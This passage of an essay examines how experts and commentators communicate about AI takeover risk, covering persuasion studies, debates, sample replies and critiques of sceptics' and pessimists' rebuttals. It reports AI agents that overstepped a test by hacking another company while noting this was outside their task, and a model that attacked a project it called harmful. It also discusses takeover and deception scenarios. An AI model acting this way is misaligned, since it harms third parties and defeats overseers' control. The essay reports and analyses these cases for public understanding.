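Baum also proposes building agreement among experts and then publicising it, as climate scientists did. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found that telling people about a scientific consensus slightly changed their own beliefs about climate change and genetically modified food. There were too few experiments on vaccines to tell whether the same was true there. Experts have no consensus on AI takeover, but they do agree on some smaller points, for example that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people.

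Baum also advises speakers to address people's motives for rejecting a claim. He thought many would dismiss superintelligence because they see technology as a tool that humans control, or because a machine that outperforms them threatens their self-respect. He suggests first affirming what listeners value, for instance by telling engineers that their work has done a lot of good. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler later found only mixed evidence that affirming people's self-worth reduces false beliefs, but showing them the information in a graph worked well. The 2026 polls suggest that dismissal is no longer the usual reaction. Baum's advice to keep the subject out of party politics still looks sound, and easier to follow than he might have expected, since 17% of voters on each side told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

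His remaining strategies aim to stop false claims from spreading:

- **Educating prominent people.** Climate scientists briefed television weather forecasters, whom the public trusts but who are not experts on climate. AI researchers who work on other problems are in a similar position when journalists ask them about superintelligence.
- **Damaging the reputation of people who spread falsehoods.** In one experiment, American state legislators who received letters about the risks of a bad fact-check made fewer false statements. Baum warns that criticism can sour relationships, and that professional contrarians may enjoy it.
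- **Putting pressure on companies.** He points to the Google employees who got the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI project.
- **Steering journalists towards real disputes.** Reporters who gave both sides of the "debate" over tobacco and cancer misled their readers. They could instead have covered a question that was still open.
- **Using the law.** An American case against tobacco companies for deceiving the public took from 1999 to 2009, and Baum himself doubts that this approach would suit superintelligence.

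Reputational penalties and one-sided coverage are much more dangerous when a claim is unresolved. If people had lost their reputations for giving high estimates of the risk in 2018, or for giving low ones, fewer people would have studied the problem. Journalists also can't treat the possibility of takeover as a settled question, like the link between smoking and cancer, because the dispute is real. An editor can still choose a better question than "Will AI kill us all?", such as whether developers could detect a model that was deceiving them.

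### What happens when people hear the arguments

The most direct test of arguments for AI risk is an informal survey of about 570 Americans by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

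In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Those numbers are small, and Grace calls the polls "scrappy", but they suggest that a lay audience's reaction depends a great deal on whether it also hears the counterarguments.

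One of the eleven "arguments" was a control, the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it among the three most compelling, though it did badly at raising their estimates of extinction risk. The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst of all at raising them. A likely explanation, from a reader's comment under the article, is that participants' estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the experts' figure gave them a reason to lower theirs. A speaker who quotes 5% as a warning may therefore make an audience less worried.

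The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent raised them less. This fits the polls, in which people worried more about misuse than about AI acting alone. It also fits Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a consultancy's account of focus groups that rated messages as they heard them. Engagious recommends discussing present problems such as jobs and data centres first, then the Hugging Face breach, and only then future catastrophes.

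That order may well hold an audience's attention, but it can also mislead them. A data centre's electricity bill is no evidence that AI will escape human control, and listeners who are already angry about the bill may not notice the change of subject. The speaker should say when the argument about takeover begins. Focus groups can't show how much a message would change the wider public's views, because they are small and Engagious did not compare randomly chosen groups.

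People answering a lay audience often correct those who talk about AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language matters. They edited published articles about chatbots and recommendation systems into two versions. One version might say that nobody understands how models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Of the 815 people whose answers they analysed, 718 read one of these versions. Across both technologies combined, the wording made no substantial difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on AI's effect on society. Years of exposure might have more effect than a single session. Still, someone with two minutes to speak can use the time better than by explaining that AI doesn't really "want" anything.

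In a study by Hou and colleagues, the content of a text affected readers more than its style did. One group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, though the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. This is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't mean that they changed by much.

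Hearing a speaker in person can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin gave him counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. But the bands are wide, the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

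Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence in their answers rose more than any other group's. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Participants chose to attend, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, so it is weak evidence about the public at large. But it suggests that an hour with one persuasive speaker can leave newcomers both more worried and more certain, so the speaker has a duty to tell them what experts dispute.

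A pilot study by Wilson supports the same conclusion. After reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned. This evidence is weaker, because people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it affected them.

### Whether to debate in public

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules award victory to the side that gains votes, but most of the audience still disagreed with them. Reporting only that the sceptics won, or only that most of the audience saw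 AI as an existential threat, is therefore misleading.

A shift of three points is small and could hide larger movements in both directions, but it fits the AI Impacts result, in which estimates fell when people saw counterarguments. An audience that has heard mostly warnings has more to learn from the sceptics, and the reverse presumably holds for one that has heard only reassurance.

The dispute over format returned in 2026, when Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to debate and replied in writing. There is a good case for either format. In a debate, the same audience hears both sides and will notice if a speaker ignores an awkward question. But a false claim made in ten seconds can take two minutes to correct, and the more persuasive speaker may have the weaker argument. Baum cites the climate campaigner George Marshall, who for this reason advised scientists not to debate professional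 deniers on television. Writing gives each side time to check the other's sources before replying, though many readers will see only the essay they already agree with.

Marshall's advice assumes that one side is clearly wrong, so it doesn't settle how to answer takeover claims. A moderated conversation may be the best compromise, if both sides take part and the moderator makes each answer the other's main point. To find out whether the audience learned anything, the organisers could ask them afterwards what each side's best argument was, as well as who won.

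Some scientists used to avoid the subject. In past AI booms, researchers promised too much, and funding then collapsed in busts known as AI winters. The computer scientist Peter Bentley warned that big claims about AI would bring money and regulation, then another winter. Baum suspected that fear of another winter made some researchers reluctant to take superintelligence seriously in public. Debating the idea, even to reject it, might also have made it look respectable. But when experts stay silent, the public hears about AI from film-makers and celebrities, and Baum lists both among the likely sources of public confusion. Most Americans now see at least a moderate risk, so experts can't stop the idea from spreading by staying silent.

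### A reply to "Will robots take over?"

Here is a reply of about 150 words from someone who thinks takeover unlikely:

> I don't expect AI to take over, either with robots as in the films or in any other way. The serious worry is about software, which can do damage through computers and people without having a body. In July, for example, a group of AI programs broke out of a test and hacked another company. They were trying to pass the test, though, and the company shut them out within days. To take over, AI would have to keep beating everyone who tried to stop it, and nobody has shown a system that can do that. I think we'll find the problems and fix them first, as we did with planes. I could be wrong, because AI is improving fast and experts disagree about the danger. So I want independent safety checks, and I'd worry more if AI began beating serious attempts to switch it off.

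| Sentence | Note |
|---|---|
| Not like in the films… | Answers at once and presents the answer as an expectation. Mentions the film image once and drops it. |
| The serious worry is about software… | Replaces the robot army with a more accurate picture, as the fire experiments suggest. |
| That worry isn't silly. | Respects the listener, who is probably at least a little worried. |
| In July, a group of AI programs… | Concedes the best-known fact on the other side before the listener brings it up. |
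| They were trying to pass the test… | True but selective. OpenAI was slow to realise that the agents might be its own, and the speaker should say so if asked. |
| To take over, AI would have to… | Gives the main reason. It doesn't cover a gradual takeover, in which hardly anyone tries to stop the AI. |
| I think we'll find the problems… | A forecast, which "I think" makes clear. A proponent would answer that after a plane crash there are still people to learn from it. |
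| I could be wrong… | Says why, so it is more than a polite disclaimer. Leaves out percentages, which would need an event, a date and a source. |
| So I'd want independent safety checks… | Gives the listener something to support, and says what would change the speaker's mind. |

Someone who takes the risk seriously could use many of the same facts:

> It could happen, though probably not with an army of robots. Companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it will do what we want. In July, AI programs that were trying to pass a test broke into another company's computers. They often noted that this was outside their task, and carried on. They weren't trying to take over the world, and I don't think today's AI could. But a much more capable system that behaved like that might be very hard to stop, and we might depend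 on it too much to switch it off. I can't tell you how likely that is, and some experts think it very unlikely. I still want companies to show that such a system is safe before they release it, and it's up to us whether to require that.

The two speakers agree about what happened in July, what present systems can't do, and the need for safety checks. They disagree about whether people would catch a more capable system in time. A listener who heard both could say what the argument is about, whereas most listeners couldn't if the speakers had just exchanged "science fiction" and "we're all going to die".

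The last sentence of the more worried reply is meant for people like Theusch, who feel they can do nothing. It also reflects a preference most people share. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### Reassurance and alarm that go too far

The evidence supports telling a lay audience that today's AI almost certainly can't take control, and that people have stopped the agents that caused trouble so far. This is reassuring, and the next incident is less likely to make the speaker look foolish or dishonest than if they had promised more. Someone who said in June 2026 that AI agents never attack anyone unless a person tells them to would have had to take it back in July. "We can always switch it off" is a similar promise, because it covers systems that nobody has built.

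Alarm can also go too far. The agents that hacked Hugging Face committed a crime, but it is false to say that AI has already tried to take over. Exaggeration can backfire even when a campaigner uses it to help prevent extinction. Listeners who discover it have a reason to discount the next warning, including an accurate one, and a frightened public may demand a bad policy as readily as a good one.

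Short replies have to leave things out, which isn't dishonest in itself. One test is whether the listener would feel misled on learning the missing fact. If the listener asked how well companies watch their AI, a sceptic would fail this test by mentioning that Hugging Face shut the agents out but hiding how long OpenAI took to notice its own part in the attack. A worried speaker would also fail it if, when asked how often such incidents happen, they described the attack without mentioning that most tests pass without one.

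People are most tempted to promise too much when the listener is frightened, such as when a child asks a teacher whether AI will kill everyone. Nobody knows enough to answer "No, never," but the teacher can truthfully say, "The AI we have now can't do that, and a lot of people are working to make sure it never does." That is probably what the child needs to hear.

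## How critics have judged the rebuttals

Scientists, journalists and public intellectuals have been answering takeover claims long enough for their record to be judged. Their critics say that many rebuttals relied on predictions about AI's limits that turned out wrong, misstated the view they opposed, attacked people instead of arguments, or repeated known errors. Most of these critics are worried about AI themselves and pick the worst rebuttals they can find, so their examples aren't a fair sample.

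### Predictions about what AI could not do

Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (March 2015) collected five calmer opinions after Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had voiced fears about AI. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, made a similar case in 2016 in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us*. The table lists some testable statements from both articles alongside two by Pinker that Alexander raised in his reply to Pinker's open letter.

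| Who and when | Testable part | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Numenta, 2015 | "There won't be an intelligence explosion" in the coming decades | Undecided. AI is speeding up AI research, but those decades aren't over. |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 2015 | People won't lose control, because they will be "very proactive" about how they field AI | No lasting loss of control, but OpenAI let faulty tests continue after an alert. |
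| Michael Littman, Brown University, 2015 | Computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" is not realistic | Right so far |
| George, 2016 | Results "will not happen all at once" | Right so far |
| George, 2016 | Developers will share progress publicly, not hide it | Largely wrong. Leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves. |
| Pinker, 2022 | Larger models would not overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums (Alexander's account) | Wrong. GPT-4 could do them. |
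| Pinker, 2023 | AI can't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | The example is out of date. The forecast depends on the measure. |

Pinker's word "exponentially" is hard to test because the answer depends on the measure. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while a test score that can't exceed 100% has to level off. Hawkins was describing machines built on principles of the human neocortex, his own approach, so he could be right about those machines without being right about GPT-6.

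Some failed predictions began as accurate descriptions. Sherman quoted the economist David Autor as writing that the challenges of automating work that needs adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". Autor cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that nobody can learn to drive from the theory of the motorcar. Autor was describing the technology of the time, but Sherman's introduction turned this into a forecast that machines would be unable to replace people in many jobs for the foreseeable future. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

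George also argued that a robot clever enough to find a way to dry up the oceans would almost certainly understand why that would be a problem. He may well have been right, but a robot could understand the problem and still dry up the oceans. In the UK institute's follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 often agreed that attacking a real person's project would be harmful and then attacked it anyway.

Pinker has made the most public forecasts of any sceptic here. A reader commenting on *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* recalled him writing that language models would always be bad at the nuances of translation. The reader, who studies Indonesian and Spanish, had just switched between the two in a conversation with a chatbot. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable these models would become, as IT之家 reported.

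The admission doesn't weaken his other arguments, such as his claim that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, because they never depended on AI remaining weak. Some newer rebuttals don't depend on that either. Mounk introduced Jerry Kaplan as someone who has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) but still thinks the danger of extinction belongs to science fiction. The abilities AI has gained since 2015 therefore don't refute Kaplan's position.

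### Misstating the other side

The longest dispute over accuracy concerns the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Émile Torres, who then worked on existential risk and published as Phil Torres, reviewed much of the chapter paragraph by paragraph. Torres found that Pinker had used at least two quotations in ways that conflicted with their authors' meaning, and complained that he relied on magazine articles where scholarly work existed.

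Torres also objected that Pinker had framed the debate as one between optimists and pessimists. Many people who worry about superintelligence are enthusiastic about technology, including Bostrom, who wrote a "Letter from Utopia" about how wonderful the future could be. Pinker urged readers to treat threats as problems to solve and not as "apocalypses in waiting", but Torres replied that researchers in the field already did this.

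Pinker wrote that few writers on technological risk think about what a "drumbeat of doom" does to people. He cited a 2013 survey in four countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, Torres answered that some writers had thought about the effect of warnings on the public. The survey is also weak support for Pinker's point, because it doesn't show that warnings made anyone more selfish. Gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements.

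Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, accuses Pinker of repeating misunderstandings after hearing them corrected. He traces them to Pinker's 2014 remark about "alpha-male psychology". The two men sat on a panel in Brussels in October 2017, where Häggström says he explained the difference between final and instrumental goals. Minutes later, he says, Pinker made an objection that this explanation had already answered. If his account is accurate, this is a more serious fault than a misquotation, because Pinker had just heard the answer and could have said why he rejected it.

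Pinker also wrote that as far as he knew "there are no projects to build an AGI", because it would be commercially dubious and the concept is "barely coherent". Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called this clearly false in 2018 and noted that there was an AGI project at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Pinker's commercial objection now looks weakest. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, investors have put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI.

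Baum was too quick, though, to call the remark about coherence clearly false. His evidence was that AGI has its own journal and professional society, but astrology has both too, so they don't show that a concept is coherent. The same Straits Times story reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced in 2026 that "AGI has arrived", while other companies were still raising money to build it. Pinker could fairly cite this as a sign that people disagree on what the term means.

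Defenders of Pinker have mostly objected to the tone of the criticism. The biologist Jerry Coyne called a later article by Torres "pugnacious" and published Pinker's response to it in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Torres had urged readers to look for more errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". An out-of-context quotation is evidence of carelessness, but showing an intent to deceive takes much more evidence. Coyne in turn wrote that Torres "seems to have it in for the New Atheists", which has no bearing on whether the quotations were accurate.

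People who agreed with Torres also doubted that the criticism would persuade anyone. One reader, commenting under *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, called it an excellent essay on fallacies but thought it too uncharitable to work as public communication. The reader added that it must be hard to write a nuanced book about twenty subjects to a deadline. A commenter on Häggström's post said that readers of Torres's article seemed to side with Pinker against a nitpicker.

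### Attacks on people

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker partly over his conduct, accusing him of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room. In his open letter, Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He denied ever criticising Alexander publicly, let alone calling him names, and added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

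Pinker's denial answers only part of the complaint, because it is mainly about Alexander himself. Alexander was objecting to the treatment of a whole group, including other people's remarks that Pinker had passed on. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker criticized both the arguments for AI catastrophe and the people who make them. He objected that the arguments ignore the history of technology and stack one dubious assumption on another. He also remarked that these people overlap with movements that had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers", but that overlap doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

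Alexander behaved no better. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words to him on stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watch him squirm. Pinker used the taunt as the first heading of his November essay. The exchange was still worth reading because both men also answered each other's arguments at length. Robbins points out in her satirical scorecard that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

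Other rebuttals rely more on the oddness of the people who give the warnings. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls this "the weirdo argument". His main example is a *New York Times* column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI leaders speak in apocalyptic tones because rationalists always talk about AI this way, not because they have seen secret evidence. Singal admits that he donates to effective altruist causes and that the AI safety world contains a lot of polyamory and other things that put people off, but says none of this is a reason to discount the warnings.

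Newport has a point, since people who share a subculture do not form their views independently. But he contrasted them with Jensen Huang, who is calmer about AI, and Singal replies that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a panic about it.

Rebuttals that point to a speaker's low rank are no stronger. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball finds it odd that a "junior researcher" set off the alarm and says that Coxon and Hubinger "might be mere foot soldiers". He then acknowledges that nobody could say this of Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball's more useful argument, which could be true whatever Hubinger's rank, is that the AI industry has been allowed to decide which questions people ask.

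In October, Zvi wrote in *AI #189* that personal attacks had become the main strategy for stopping the spread of concern about AI. He is a committed supporter of AI safety and gave no count of such attacks. Some sceptics have also defended people they disagree with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the idea of AI killing everyone by 2030 is absurd, but his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) begins by correcting falsehoods about Coxon. One writer had called Coxon an entry-level employee, though he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and others had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus then separates what Coxon could know, such as what his colleagues believed, from speculation.

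### Lists of known errors

Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts his p(doom) at 99.99%, classifies sceptics and their objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). His types of sceptic include people outside the field, AI researchers who don't work on safety (he calls them "wrong experts"), professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of the argument, and people with a financial interest or a bias. He sorts the objections into six categories. The assessments in the last column of the table are not his.

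| Category | Objections he names | Example | Assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far away | Much weaker than in 2021 |
| Technical | 13 | We can always turn it off | True of most current systems, unresolved for future ones |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety work yet | False |
| Ethics | 4 | Let the smarter beings win | A value judgment, which evidence alone can't settle |
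| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers aren't worried | Doubtful, since more than three-quarters of the experts in Field's small survey thought technical researchers should be concerned |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems | Unresolved |

A responder can use the list to check whether an objection already has a standard answer. But some of these objections are false, some are unresolved and some are about values, so treating them all as the same kind of mistake is misleading.

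*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". One category, "Crux of Time Illusion", covers claims that the danger is too distant to matter, and another is called "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". Because the scheme classifies every objection as a mistake, none can turn out to be correct, and the scheme assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

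They cite AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's view that there is a 90% chance of things going well by default as a sign of false confidence about time. But that leaves up to a 10% chance of things going badly, which is close to the figure Hubinger gave as a warning. It is inconsistent to count such an estimate as an insight when a worried person gives it and an illusion when a hopeful person does.

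Yampolskiy's earlier paper is circular in a similar way. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and he finds this consensus in the AI safety community and in open letters. But people who think the danger is imaginary rarely join that community, and he discounts AI researchers outside it as the wrong experts. By his own account, a panel convened by the main American AI society in 2009 was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control. His comparison with climate change denial fails because climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring the climate.

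Yampolskiy says "skepticism" is the better word for doubts about future superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

The 2023 survey answers some objections better than others. It quotes Michael Littman comparing work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. A good reply is that Christiano and his colleagues published their work on training AI from human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT. But the survey gives a poor answer to Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of events and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful and that a machine in the wrong hands is a disaster. Both points may be true, but neither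 shows that Shermer's sequence is shorter or more probable than he claims.

Sceptics classify their opponents in the same way. Andrew Ng's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) tries to explain why knowledgeable people warn of extinction, and discusses investors, regulation and science fiction. C. S. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism", which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Such an explanation is useful only after the argument has failed for other reasons.

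### The same tests for takeover claims

People who warn of takeover have also predicted dates that proved wrong. The statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. The robots with the brain power of cats that Kevin Warwick forecast for 2002 did not arrive that year. Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the parody about supersized machines, pointed out in 2022 that the young Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to kill everyone by default. *AI 2027* gave 2027 only as the most likely year, so it does not yet count as a failed prediction.

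In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus quoted with approval the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the pessimists' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong". That was an overstatement, because four months later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, much as pessimists had said AI systems might. Marcus and Mock also argue that talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and made the American government eager to use the technology in war. This criticism could hold even if the forecasts were right, but to support it they would need evidence of what officials would have done without the warnings.

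Critics also accuse people worried about AI takeover of changing their argument when challenged. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", though a critic can deal with this by saying which version they are answering. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* alleges something close to a motte-and-bailey, in which a person makes a bold claim but defends a modest one under pressure. Here the bold claim is that AI will develop malign intentions, and the modest one is that it doesn't matter whether it does. This is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares's school, because in 2014 Bostrom had already described a hypothetical machine that turns people into paper clips without malice. The complaint better fits people who say that everyone will die and, when challenged, say only that it could happen.

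Changing an argument can be reasonable rather than evasive. Pessimists now worry less about badly written goals and more about training because developers stopped writing goals into their systems. A conclusion that never changes, whatever happens to the arguments for it, should arouse suspicion. Sceptics as a group have moved from "AI is too weak to be dangerous" to "AI is powerful and still not dangerous". Anyone who has personally made that move should be able to say how much of their earlier confidence came from AI's weakness, and reduce their confidence by that much.

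People who worry about AI takeover have misquoted and insulted others too. Aaron Scher overstated what AI researchers had said in a survey, and Häggström corrected Pinker but also questioned his honesty. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's line that a man won't understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it, and sceptics say much the same about safety researchers.

### Which rebuttals have lasted

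Rebuttals that named a task AI couldn't do, or claimed that nobody was trying to build AGI, have aged worst. Those that relied on developers to be cautious have also aged badly. Horvitz expected developers to be proactive, while Pinker now says he didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release their products.

The objections to the ideas that AI will suddenly awaken and that progress will arrive all at once have held up well, but they apply only to the film version of the claim and to the fastest forecasts. The criticism of precise probabilities has also held up, because nobody has since found a reliable way to calculate the chance of takeover. The forecast that there will be no intelligence explosion could still prove right, but METR's evidence from Anthropic makes that less likely than it seemed in 2015.

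The arguments from physical obstacles and slow institutions are also unresolved, but unlike the list of AI's failures, they could still hold if AI improved. Xing gave reasons why making a working pathogen would remain difficult for a cleverer machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave reasons why such a machine would still spread slowly through hospitals and courts. Before publishing a rebuttal, a sceptic can ask whether it would still be persuasive if next year's model overcame all the current failures.
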